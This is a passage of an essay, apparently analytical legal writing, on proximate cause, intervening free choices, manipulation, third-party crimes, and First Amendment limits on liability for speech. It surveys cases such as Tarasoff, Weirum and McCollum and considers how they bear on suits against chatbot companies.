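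- **Threat.** A robber tells a cashier that he will shoot her unless she opens the safe. She thinks quickly and opens it. She has made a decision, and a sensible one, but the robber is responsible for the loss and she is not.
- **Inducement.** A man pays an acquaintance to burn down a barn. The acquaintance was free to refuse, so he is fully responsible. The man who paid him is responsible too, because he supplied the motive.
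- **Advice.** A woman urges her brother to hit a neighbor who has insulted him. He thinks it over and does so. Honoré thought it unnatural to say that an adviser causes such an act, as one would say of someone who coerces or deceives, but he saw advising and encouraging as close enough to causing that the law could still impose responsibility.
- **Deception.** A man promises a weak swimmer that he will rescue him if he gets into trouble, and has no intention of doing so. The swimmer knows that the water is deep, but the false promise has led him to underestimate the danger. He did not choose to take the risk that he actually faced.
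- **Opportunity.** In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for two hours and left his customer's front door unlocked, and a thief came in. The decorator had given the thief no reason to steal. The court made him pay for the loss anyway.

Whether the decorator, or the taxi driver who left his key in the ignition, is responsible depends on whether he should have guarded against other people's choices. When someone persuades another person to act, the issue is instead how the persuasion affected that person's decision. The persuader cannot defend himself merely by showing that the other person decided, since he was trying to bring about that decision.

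A single statement can provide both the opportunity and the motive for harm. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg mentions people who reveal the identities of convicted criminals or political activists online, intending that others will harass or attack them. Such a post gives an opportunity to readers who were already looking for the person, and it may also give a motive to readers who had never heard of that person.

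Persuasion also makes cause in fact harder to establish. People usually decide for several reasons, and it may be impossible to tell whether someone would have decided differently without one of them. Honoré argued that advice can contribute to a decision even when nobody can show that the person would have acted otherwise without it, as long as the reasons the person considered were together enough to move them. A court that insists on the but-for test would reject a claim based on such evidence.

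If a free choice ends the causal chain, a man who talks his friend into a murder has not caused it. Criminal law has long charged him as an accomplice instead. Williams thought the rules on accomplices existed to fill this gap. Those rules cover only certain contributions, such as aiding or encouraging a crime.

### Causing a voluntary act

In an essay first published in 1964 and reprinted in *Doing & Deserving* (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg denied that a free choice leaves a gap in the causal chain. He saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act, since people prompt one another to act all the time, sometimes on purpose.

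Feinberg compared provoking someone to act to pulling a trigger. If a slight and ordinary provocation is enough, the person's own character mainly explains the act, and the act is mostly his. If only an extraordinary provocation could have moved him, the act belongs partly to whoever provoked him. Feinberg proposed replacing the voluntary intervention principle with the view that the more "expectable" someone's behavior is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes "expectable" to cover both what people commonly do and what the first person had special reason to expect from this particular person.

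The article treats *Wallace* as a perfect example. The victim endured painful treatment for as long as he had any hope of improvement. He wanted to die only because his whole life had been ruined, and his attacker had meant to ruin it. This argument is persuasive, but the jury saw the case differently when the judges asked about foreseeability, a concept close to what Feinberg meant.

Feinberg's approach is less clear about people who are easily moved. A casual remark that would hardly bother anyone else might push a suicidal man toward an attempt. The comparison with a trigger suggests that his act is mostly his own. But if the speaker knew about his condition, the attempt was also predictable, which suggests the opposite. *Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that someone who consciously exploits a weakness cannot excuse himself by pointing out how easy it was to exploit. That conclusion does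 not cover a speaker who carelessly failed to notice the danger.

Defenders of Hart and Honoré can reply that predicting an act does not make it one's own. A shopkeeper may be almost certain that a particular customer will steal from him, but the theft is still entirely the customer's doing. If predictability preserved the causal connection, people whose actions contributed to a theft would bear more responsibility when the thief was habitual than when he had never stolen before. Williams made a related point when he separated explaining behavior scientifically from deciding who must answer for it.

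The reply is strong when the first person only provided an opportunity, but much weaker when he supplied the motive. Hart and Honoré did not rely on the voluntary intervention principle in cases of the second kind, so the two sides disagree less about persuasion than their general statements suggest.

### Choices and causal chains

Moore's objection is more basic. According to the summary in Beebee's *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013), Moore thinks that when the law makes liability depend on causation, "causation" should mean a relation that exists whatever anyone thinks about it. He compares causation to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which weaken as they spread. On this view, an earlier act may contribute more or less to a harm, and its contribution may eventually fade to nothing, but a later choice has no special power to cancel it. There may be good moral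 reasons not to hold the first person liable, but in Moore's view those reasons are not facts about causation.

Hart and Honoré appealed to common sense, and there is evidence that they described it correctly. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the special weight they gave to choices and abnormal events. These findings suggest that jurors who hear the word "cause" will think more like Hart and Honoré than like Moore, but they do not answer Moore's doubt that popular opinion can settle what causes what.

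Simester offers a better answer. In the New Zealand case *Hart*, a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where she drowned when the tide came in. No continuous physical process leads from the assault to the drowning, because the tide killed her and the man did not cause the tide. If direct physical causation is the only kind, he merely created an opportunity for her to drown. Simester thinks this is plainly too narrow, since the man put her in the water's path.

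He concludes that lawyers have misdescribed what their rules do. *Hart* involved two separate physical processes, and connecting them required a legal reason. The rules on intervening acts set out when judges may make that connection. On his account, a free choice is one reason not to connect two processes that were separate from the start, rather than a break in a single chain.

Whether to attribute a harm to someone's earlier act is partly a moral decision, so different branches of law can decide it differently. Simester imagines a man who beats another unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of a city, where a member of a rival gang finds him and shoots him dead. The first attacker foresaw that this might happen. Criminal courts would generally say that the first attacker did not kill the victim, while a court hearing a claim for damages would typically hold him liable for the death.

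Other critics doubt that Moore's metaphysics can achieve what he wants it to. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, argues that it leaves the standard hard cases unresolved and produces counterintuitive results. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, complains that Moore relies too heavily on his own intuitions. Still, if Moore is right that a person's choice does not literally break a causal chain, a judge who rules that a suicide "broke the chain" has decided who should bear the loss, and owes the parties reasons for that decision.

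### Foreseeable choices

Supporters of the scope-of-risk test would say that the law needs no separate rule about intervening choices. In their view, if the risk that made the defendant careless included another person's choice, the defendant is liable when that person makes it. Honoré describes how such critics would handle a case in which a careless motorist injures a pedestrian and a hospital then gives the pedestrian the wrong treatment. They would decide who ought to bear the risk of medical errors rather than debate whether the hospital's mistake was abnormal enough to break the chain of causation.

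As in the taxi case, though, the result depends on how one describes the risk. In one of Honoré's examples, a man wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The man is responsible if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by instead. If the risk is described as the walker ending up in the canal, both cases fall within it. Anyone who thinks that being thrown in is a different risk from falling in has probably already decided that other people's choices should be treated differently from other causes.

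Moore makes a similar point with a bomb. A man plants explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, and the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it because he enjoys explosions. The guard dies in the way the bomber foresaw, so the death seems to be within the risk. But under the usual rules on intervening acts, the bomber did not legally cause it. One could save the test by redescribing the risk as the danger from the bomber's own lighting of the fuse, but that brings back the special rule about choices under another name.

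These examples do not help a defendant who had a duty to guard against the choice that someone then made. The hospital in *Hunt* had to protect a patient from himself, and the decorator should have locked the door against thieves. Hart and Honoré's category of opportunities allows liability in both cases. The disagreement is about choices that the defendant could have foreseen but had no particular duty to prevent.

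### Manipulation and shared responsibility

Manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, falls between a threat and honest advice. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint knows why she is doing it, but someone who has been manipulated does not, and may believe the idea was his own.

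Manipulation has no agreed definition. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, surveys uses of the word in medicine, politics and law, and finds that they all involve deception or trickery. Krook also stresses that people are easier to manipulate by someone they trust or depend on emotionally. He is mainly concerned with chatbots that offer therapy, which he worries could reinforce a user's low mood over weeks or months through conversations that each seem insignificant. He doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine would prevent this, because they may grow attached to it anyway.

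Krook's example is hard to fit into a definition of manipulation based on secrecy. The user knows what he is talking to, can read every word, and may not have been told anything false, but he cannot easily see the effect of the conversations as a whole. If that effect counts as hidden, influence can be manipulative even when each message, taken alone, looks like ordinary sympathy or advice.

The English murder case of *Field* also involved a long campaign against the victim. The defendant had convinced the victim of his affection and knew that he would inherit under the victim's will. Over several months he secretly gave the victim drugs that confused him, hoping the victim would believe he was losing his mind and kill himself. When that failed, the defendant encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and the victim died. The defense argued that the victim had chosen to drink. The Court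 of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the victim had not made an informed choice because he did not know that the defendant wanted him dead. It compared him to the weak swimmer with the false friend.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* rejects the comparison because the false promise of rescue made swimming more dangerous than the swimmer realized, while the defendant's secret purpose did not make the whisky more dangerous. The article finds a better explanation in the months before that evening, when the defendant had destroyed the victim's trust in his own mind and given him reasons to escape into drink. This fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence, because the victim knew what he was drinking but not how the defendant had affected his judgment in choosing to drink it.

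The defendant's intention mattered too. English lawyers have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote, and the California court in *Tate* relied on similar reasoning. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that the foreseeability requirement is meant to protect people from liability for results that gave them no reason to act differently. Someone who is trying to bring about a death already has a reason to stop. But a nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, has not killed him if it does, because suggesting a trip does not amount to a plan to bring about a death.

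Influence can create responsibility even when it leaves the other person's choice completely free. Blomberg imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same probability of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, because each time he intended the death and brought it about in the way he foresaw.

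Stringer told no lie, made no threat and did nothing to impair Omar's reasoning. In Blomberg's view, Stringer's blame does not reduce Omar's, because each can be fully to blame for the same killing. This view is the most direct challenge to the idea that an act must belong either to one person or to the other. It depends on accepting that people can be to blame for results that are partly a matter of luck, which some philosophers deny. Blomberg also allows that the law might have policy reasons for not holding Stringer liable.

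Unlike Stringer, most defendants in negligence cases did not want anyone to die. Blomberg suggests only briefly that a person who recklessly or negligently leads someone else to do wrong can share responsibility for it, and thinks such a person would be less than fully to blame. Comparative fault lets a jury reflect this lesser blame in the damages.

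## Crimes by third parties and the duty to guard against them

Courts once treated a stranger's deliberate crime much as they treated suicide, and held that it relieved anyone who had been careless earlier of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1910), a tank car had derailed in Louisville, and gasoline had filled the gutters and pooled in the street. Charles Duerr threw a match into one of the pools, and the explosion injured Watson. According to Open Casebook's *Watson v. Ky. & Ind. Bridge & Ry Co*, Duerr said he had lit a cigar and thrown the match away without noticing the gasoline, but other evidence suggested that he had meant to ignite it.

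Under the Kentucky rule, liability for the spill depended on Duerr's state of mind. Anyone who lets gasoline run into a street should expect a careless match, so the people responsible for the spill would still be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously. Hart and Honoré later defended a similar distinction, but Duerr's intent changed neither how careless the spill was nor how badly Watson was hurt.

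In 1991 Kentucky's highest court called the rule that a third party's crime relieves a negligent party of liability an "archaic doctrine" that courts had rejected everywhere. *Brief of Professors of Tort Law, Statutory Interpretation, and Firearms Regulation* (Lytton, Levin and colleagues, 2024) cited that decision and thirteen others to the U.S. Supreme Court. An Indiana court held that an arsonist's crime did not relieve a landlord of liability for failing to provide an emergency exit. A Massachusetts court upheld a verdict against a landlord who had negligently entrusted an apartment key to a custodian, who murdered a child in a vacant apartment. Utah's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a stolen-car suit in 1982, but in 1996 it accepted that someone who leaves keys in a car where theft is especially likely may be liable for harm the thief does while fleeing the police.

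A California appeals court wrote in 1993 that a crime will "ordinarily" supersede earlier negligence, in a decision quoted in the commentary to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025).

### When the crime is part of the risk

Three sections of the Restatement (Second) replaced the old presumption with more flexible rules. Section 302B concerns whether the defendant was negligent. Under it, an act or omission can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that someone will deliberately harm another person, even if that harm would be a crime.

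Section 448 applies when the defendant's negligence gave someone the opportunity to commit a crime. The crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realized, or should have realized, that he was likely to create such an opportunity and that someone might take it. The American Law Institute first published this rule in 1934 and, as Lytton and colleagues point out, kept the same wording in 1965. Under Section 449, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made him negligent. The same rule applies to innocent and careless acts.

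Suppose a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries, and an intruder attacks a tenant. Ignoring the lock is careless because an intruder might get in and do harm, so the attack does not relieve the landlord of liability. The deliberate push into the sidewalk hole does relieve the person who left the hole open, because the hazard there was an accidental fall.

California's jury instruction follows section 448 but requires the defendant to prove that he did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act. The Judicial Council of California also quotes a decision that limits this defense for manufacturers. Someone had thrown a piece of concrete at a truck, and the claimants blamed the design of the windshield. The jury heard a version of the instruction and found for the manufacturer.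 The appeals court held that the instruction was wrong for a design defect claim, because the thrower had not been taking advantage of the windshield's angle or composition. On this reasoning, a manufacturer sued over a defect may be less able to use someone else's crime as a defense than a defendant sued for negligence.

### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

*Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in a Tulane law journal, identifies two powerful defenses in these cases: that the crime was a superseding cause, and that the defendant had no duty to protect anyone from it. The second defense was enough to decide *Nally*.

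People generally have a duty to take care not to endanger others through their own conduct, but no duty to stop someone else from doing harm. For example, a man who hands his car keys to a drunk friend has created a risk, while a passer-by who watches the friend drive away has only failed to prevent one, even if he could easily have taken the keys.

Judges decide whether a duty exists but usually leave proximate cause to a jury, so a company that can describe its conduct as a failure to prevent a crime may win on a motion to dismiss. That description is often open to argument. The taxi driver in *Snell*, for example, failed to remove a key, but he also left an unlocked cab where thieves were likely to find it.

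Lawyers can present the same objection in terms of duty or causation. In the gun case that Lytton and colleagues addressed in their brief, the manufacturers argued that a crime ends liability unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim. The professors replied that this confused duty with causation. They agreed that a person isn't liable for a crime just because it was foreseeable, but argued that proximate cause exists if the defendant's own wrongful conduct foreseeably increased the risk of the crime and the resulting harm.

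### A therapist's warning

A special relationship can create a duty to protect people from a danger the defendant did not create. The leading example is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that in August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to a hospital. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

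The therapists argued that they owed Tarasoff no duty because she was not their patient. The court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough, since under section 315 of the Restatement (Second) the duty can come from a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court compared the case to earlier decisions that had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the facts, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

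The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The court replied that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing correctly. The second point answers the objection in Tarasoff's case, but not in the case of a therapist who failed to recognize a danger and must defend that judgment after someone has died.

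The therapists also argued that patients would stop speaking openly if they expected their therapists to warn others. The court recognized the value of confidentiality but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. Twelve years later, in *Nally*, the same court gave much more weight to a similar worry about people who confide in church counselors.

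The campus police had also been told about Poddar and had briefly held him, but they were not liable because the parents had identified no relationship between him and the officers that would create a duty to Tarasoff. The court declined to decide whether foreseeability could ever be enough without such a relationship. It also did not find that the therapists had been negligent. It allowed the parents to amend their complaint to claim that the therapists negligently failed to warn, but state law gave the therapists immunity for failing to have Poddar confined.

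Justice Tobriner, who wrote the opinion, described duties as "not discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions that a certain type of case should lead to liability. The considerations he listed included foreseeability, moral blame, the burden on the defendant and the "closeness of the connection" between the conduct and the injury. The last closely resembles proximate cause, so a judge who finds no duty may already have decided part of the causal dispute.

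### Custody and control

In the House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the relationship was custody. In September 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour, England. The offenders were serving sentences of Borstal training, a form of detention for people between fifteen and twenty. According to the assumed facts, the officers disobeyed their instructions by going to bed and leaving the trainees unsupervised. Seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and collided with another, whose owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

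The Home Office argued that nobody can be liable for a wrong committed by another adult who is neither his servant nor acting on his behalf. Lord Reid answered that the owners were suing over the officers' own carelessness. In his view, an intervening human act, whether innocent or criminal, breaks the causal chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". A foreseeable possibility was not enough, because a person who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call winning the natural and probable result of buying it. The trainees all had criminal records, five had escaped from similar institutions before, and boats were moored all around the island.

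Lord Reid supported his test with a Scottish case from 1889. A promoter had drawn a crowd by advertising that a balloonist would descend near a recreation ground, and the crowd broke into a neighboring field and ruined the crops. Although the promoter had no control over the crowd, the judges let the landowners' claim go ahead because the landowners could try to show that the crowd's behavior was the natural and probable result of the event.

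The requirement that the act be very likely is hard to defend when the possible harm is severe. Suppose a hospital releases a patient who has a one-in-ten chance of killing his wife. The release would be extremely careless, but a killing would not be very likely, so Lord Reid's test would seem to relieve the hospital of liability. Section 449 would not, because the risk of a killing is what makes the release careless.

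Lord Diplock narrowed liability by limiting the duty instead. He reasoned that the whole public bears the risk of crime and that trainees often offend again after their lawful release. An escape adds the particular danger that the trainee will steal or damage nearby property while avoiding capture. The officers therefore owed a duty only to people whose property they could expect to be at risk in this way. This could include the owner of a boat moored off the island, but presumably not someone whose house an escaped trainee burgled months later in another city.

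He also thought courts should not second-guess a deliberate policy of giving trainees more freedom, as long as a reasonable person could believe that it helped to reform them. That protection would not cover officers who had ignored their orders. Because the judges were deciding a preliminary issue, the owners would still have had to prove the facts at trial.

### Giving a weapon to someone unfit to have it

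A shopkeeper can refuse to sell a customer a gun, even though he has no custody of the customer and no professional relationship with him. If he supplies a gun to somebody he knows or should know is unfit to have it, he may be liable for negligent entrustment. Viorst notes in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities* that the person who misuses the weapon can be liable as well.

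In *Bernethy v. Walt Failor's, Inc.* (1982), a Supreme Court of Washington case, Robert Fleming had been drinking for most of 24 hours when he left his estranged wife, Phoebe, at a bar and walked to a gun shop half a block away. He asked for a rifle for his son. The owner, Walt Failor, put the rifle and ammunition on the counter, began the paperwork and turned away to check Fleming's credit by phone. Fleming picked up the gun and walked out. Failor followed him and asked for payment, but Fleming threatened him with the gun, went back to the bar and killed Phoebe.

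The evidence about Fleming's condition conflicted. Failor said he had noticed only a slight smell of alcohol, and another customer saw no sign of drunkenness. Fleming remembered staggering into the shop and leaning on the counter to hold himself up. His blood alcohol level after the killing was 0.23 percent.

The trial judge ended the case before trial, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed. It adopted section 390 of the Restatement (Second), which applies to anyone who supplies an object to someone they have reason to know is likely to use it dangerously because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The court held that "otherwise" could include drunkenness. No state law prohibited selling a rifle to a drunk person, but the court inferred what public policy required from a law against giving pistols to certain unfit people. It also rejected the argument that Fleming's crime automatically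 relieved the shop of liability, and left proximate cause to a jury. The shop argued that Fleming had stolen the gun, but Failor had already agreed to sell it and had left it within Fleming's reach.

Section 390 applies whether the recipient harms himself, as in a suicide, or attacks someone else. Its main limit is the supplier's knowledge of the particular recipient. *Steven Raymond, Appellant V. David Lee Craig Jr. And Georgianna Craig, Respondent* recounts a case in which a Washington appeals court refused to hold a family liable after their daughter's guest stole a gun from their house and killed a man with it during a robbery. The court declined to base a duty solely on the family's ownership of the gun, its theft and its later criminal use, because private gun ownership raised too many matters of legitimate public debate.

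### Manufacturers several steps away

A gun manufacturer usually knows nothing about the person who eventually commits a crime with its gun. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers over sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. The main obstacle was the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a federal statute that protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse of their products. The statute still permits a suit if a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was "a proximate cause" of the harm. Mexico therefore had to allege more than negligence, and claimed that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales.

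The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's aiding-and-abetting claim against Smith & Wesson in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. To aid and abet a crime, a company must take part in it and want to bring it about. Selling a product in the ordinary way is not enough, even if the company knows that some buyers will misuse it. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough either, unless the company had an independent duty to act.

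Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that doctors were buying from it illegally. In 2023 the Court rejected a suit against Twitter and other social media companies over an ISIS terrorist attack. ISIS supporters had used the companies' platforms, but the companies had given them no special treatment or encouragement.

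Mexico's complaint was closer to the second case. It did not identify the dealers who had broken the law or any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave little reason to believe the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Mexico also complained about military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, but the Court noted that these could appeal to many lawful buyers.

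A defendant can be negligent without meeting this test. The Washington gun seller did not want Fleming to kill his wife, so he would not be liable for aiding the killing, but a jury could still hold him liable for carelessly supplying the rifle. Likewise, a claimant who sues a chatbot company for negligence over a killing by a user does not have to show that the company wanted the killing to happen.

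The manufacturers had also asked the Court to rule more broadly that a company selling a lawful product does not proximately cause the harm when an independent criminal misuses it. Lytton and colleagues argued that the statute was inconsistent with such a rule. In claims over defective guns, Congress had expressly made a shooter's deliberate crime the "sole proximate cause" of the harm, which would have been unnecessary if a crime always had that effect. The rule would also make the exception for companies that break sales laws almost useless, since the exception's examples include helping to sell a gun to someone legally barred from owning one. This is a strong argument about the statute, but it does not establish that any particular company's violation caused a particular shooting.

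The Court did not decide the issue. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* explains that it did not need to, because the aiding-and-abetting claim failed. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurrence that her view of the statute did not settle whether the same business practices could create liability under other laws. Bloomberg Law's *Scope of Gunmaker Liability Shield Left Unclear by SCOTUS Ruling* mentions a separate suit against Smith & Wesson by victims of the 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois.

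## Broadcasts, books, texts and apps that moved people to act, 1975 to 2026

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech, so a family that sues a broadcaster, songwriter or publisher over words faces an obstacle that does not arise in a suit against a gun shop. The amendment limits awards of damages as well as criminal penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in 1964 that the fear of paying damages can inhibit speakers even more than the fear of prosecution.

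A judge can therefore reject such a claim because the speaker owed no duty, because the listener's own act was a superseding cause, or because the Constitution protects the words. Judges often discuss all three grounds but rule on only one or two.

### A radio contest

In July 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station with almost half of the area's teenage radio audience, sent a disc jockey known as the Real Don Steele around the region in a conspicuous red car. The station announced where he was heading, and the first person to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a small cash prize. Two drivers aged 17 and 19 got to one of his stops too late to win. Each decided to follow Steele to the next, and they competed for the spot behind him at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned, killing its driver. The 17-year-old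 stopped to tell a police officer about the crash, then continued after Steele and collected a prize.

A jury awarded the dead man's family $300,000 against the 19-year-old and the station. The Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict against the station in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975).

KHJ argued that it had no special relationship with its listeners that would oblige it to control them. The court replied that the special-relationship requirement protects people who fail to prevent a harm, whereas KHJ had created the risk and so owed the ordinary duty of care. KHJ also warned that a department store would now be liable whenever customers rushed to a sale. The court rejected the comparison because haste at a sale is a side effect of limited stock, while KHJ had set up a race on public streets and kept urging its listeners on, when it could have run a safer contest.

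On causation, the court followed the reasoning of section 449 of the Restatement (Second). Reckless driving by excited teenagers was the hazard that made the contest negligent, so it did not relieve the station of liability. The court stated this principle for innocent and negligent reactions, and did not consider a listener who rammed another car on purpose.

The court rejected the free-speech defense in a few lines, reasoning that physical injury is not lawful just because words caused it. The judges did not mention the test the U.S. Supreme Court had adopted six years earlier for speech that leads to lawbreaking.

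### The incitement test

That test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about taking revenge on the government. A state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if

- the speaker means to provoke imminent lawbreaking, and
- the words are likely to provoke it.

In 1973 the Court applied the test to a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. It held that a call to act at some indefinite time was not incitement, and that speech did not become incitement merely because it tended to lead to violence.

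The incitement test suits a speech to an angry crowd better than a magazine read alone. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a 1981 article that described a dangerous sexual practice in detail. The article warned readers at least ten times that the practice could harm or kill them. A 14-year-old boy tried it and died, and a friend found him the next morning with the magazine open at the article. The trial judge dismissed the negligence and product claims but let a jury decide whether the article had incited the boy. The jury awarded his mother and his friend $182,000 in total.

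The appeals court accepted the jurors' view that the boy had read the article immediately beforehand and that his reaction did not come from a psychological abnormality. It still reversed the award, because the article could not fairly be read as advocating the practice, let alone inciting it. The mother and the friend had proved much of what cause in fact requires, but they lost on free speech grounds. The court did not decide whether the magazine owed the boy a duty of care, because they had not appealed the dismissal of the negligence claim.

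They had also asked for a looser test when nonpolitical speech had caused actual harm. The Fifth Circuit refused, fearing that a family could then sue over an article about hang-gliding. The court criticized *Weirum* for not explaining how to separate protected speech about dangerous ideas from speech too dangerous to protect. It also suggested that KHJ's announcements may have deserved less protection than an article because they advertised the station.

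Judge Jones agreed with the result only because of how the parties had tried the case. She argued that adolescents may treat a warning as an invitation, and that a publisher could insure itself against such claims, as manufacturers do. In her view, the Constitution gives less protection to commercial speech and speech on private matters, and pornography should also receive less. Her argument shows that the incitement test need not govern every kind of speech, but it depends heavily on her low opinion of this magazine. The same argument would be harder to apply to a medical textbook that described the same practice.

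### Songs and video games

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with alcohol and emotional problems, killed himself in October 1984 while listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. His parents alleged that one of the songs presented suicide as the only way out and contained half-hidden lyrics urging it. They also alleged that Osbourne and his record company aimed the music at troubled young people, who felt he was speaking to them personally. The trial judge dismissed the suit on a demurrer, and the California Court of Appeal affirmed the dismissal in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988).

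On free speech, the judges asked whether Osbourne intended his music to cause listeners' imminent suicide and whether it was likely to do so. They answered no to both, because none of the lyrics ordered anyone to do anything at a particular time and reasonable people do not take song lyrics as literal commands.

The judges also held that the parents would have lost even without the First Amendment, because the defendants owed John no duty. They weighed much the same factors as *Tarasoff*, but required a very high degree of foreseeability because of what society would lose if artists had to censor themselves. They found the suicide unforeseeable as a matter of law. They did not decide whether it was a superseding cause, but they counted the remote connection between the recordings and the death as a reason not to find a duty.

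The parents relied on *Weirum*. The judges answered that KHJ had urged its listeners to act while they were driving, whereas Osbourne had made his recordings years earlier. They said there had been no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

This distinction matters for chatbots, which reply to a particular user within seconds and adapt to what he has written. However, KHJ had also encouraged dangerous behavior, so a family relying on *Weirum* would need evidence that the chatbot did something similar. A live conversation about despair does not necessarily encourage anyone to die.

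The parents' claims of intentional wrongdoing failed too. Under *Tate*, they had to allege that the defendants intended to cause injury, and knowing that some fragile listener might react badly was not enough. California's law against encouraging suicide required a specific intent that the person die and direct participation in the events leading to the death. Later suits over Osbourne's music also failed. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to revive two brought by the families of Georgia teenagers.

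*James v. Meow Media, Inc* (2002) concerned violence against others. In December 1997 Michael Carneal, a 14-year-old, killed three students and wounded five at his high school in Paducah, Kentucky. The parents of the dead students sued companies that had produced or run the video games, film and websites he used. They alleged that this material had desensitized him to violence, and that he would not have killed anyone without it. The trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, upheld the dismissal.

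The court's main ruling was that the companies owed the victims no duty. In Kentucky, a judge decides whether harm was foreseeable enough to create a duty. These judges thought Carneal's reaction was too idiosyncratic for the companies to anticipate, since millions of people play such games without killing anyone. They admitted that this looked like little more than an assertion, because it was quite possible to predict that someone like Carneal existed.

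They therefore added two policy arguments: people can usually assume that others will not commit deliberate crimes, and making the companies pay would imply that the killer was not entirely responsible. The second argument resembles Glanville Williams's, although he was writing about sane adults and Carneal was a child. It is not very convincing, because a killer's prison sentence does not become shorter when somebody else pays damages and, as Blomberg argued, one person's blame need not reduce another's.

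The court recognized that someone who gives a dangerous person the means to commit a crime may owe a duty to the victims. But in every such case it had found, the defendant knew about that person's tendencies and had supplied something more tangible than ideas. The companies had never heard of Carneal. A chatbot company may hold a record of a user's threats, which would weaken the argument that it did not know the user was dangerous, but its chatbot would still have supplied only words.

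The Sixth Circuit said that Carneal's act would probably be a superseding cause, but did not decide the question. Kentucky's highest court had held in 1991 that an arsonist's crime did not free a landlord from liability when the landlord had piled up flammable trash. The Sixth Circuit noted that a landlord's duty to his tenants was well established, and thought Kentucky judges would be less generous to claimants in other kinds of cases.

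It also left the constitutional question open but treated the danger to free speech as a further reason to find no duty. When a legislature restricts what children may see, judges can read the statute and check whether it restricts too much. A jury that finds a company negligent does not have to say which precaution the company should have taken, so an appeals court has no clear rule to review. This is a problem with negligence claims over speech, though a trial judge could reduce it by asking jurors to identify the precaution.

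The parents also argued that the games and the film were defective products. The judges agreed that a video cassette would be a product if it exploded and injured someone, but held that the ideas and images recorded on it, which the parents were suing over, were not.

### A manual for murder

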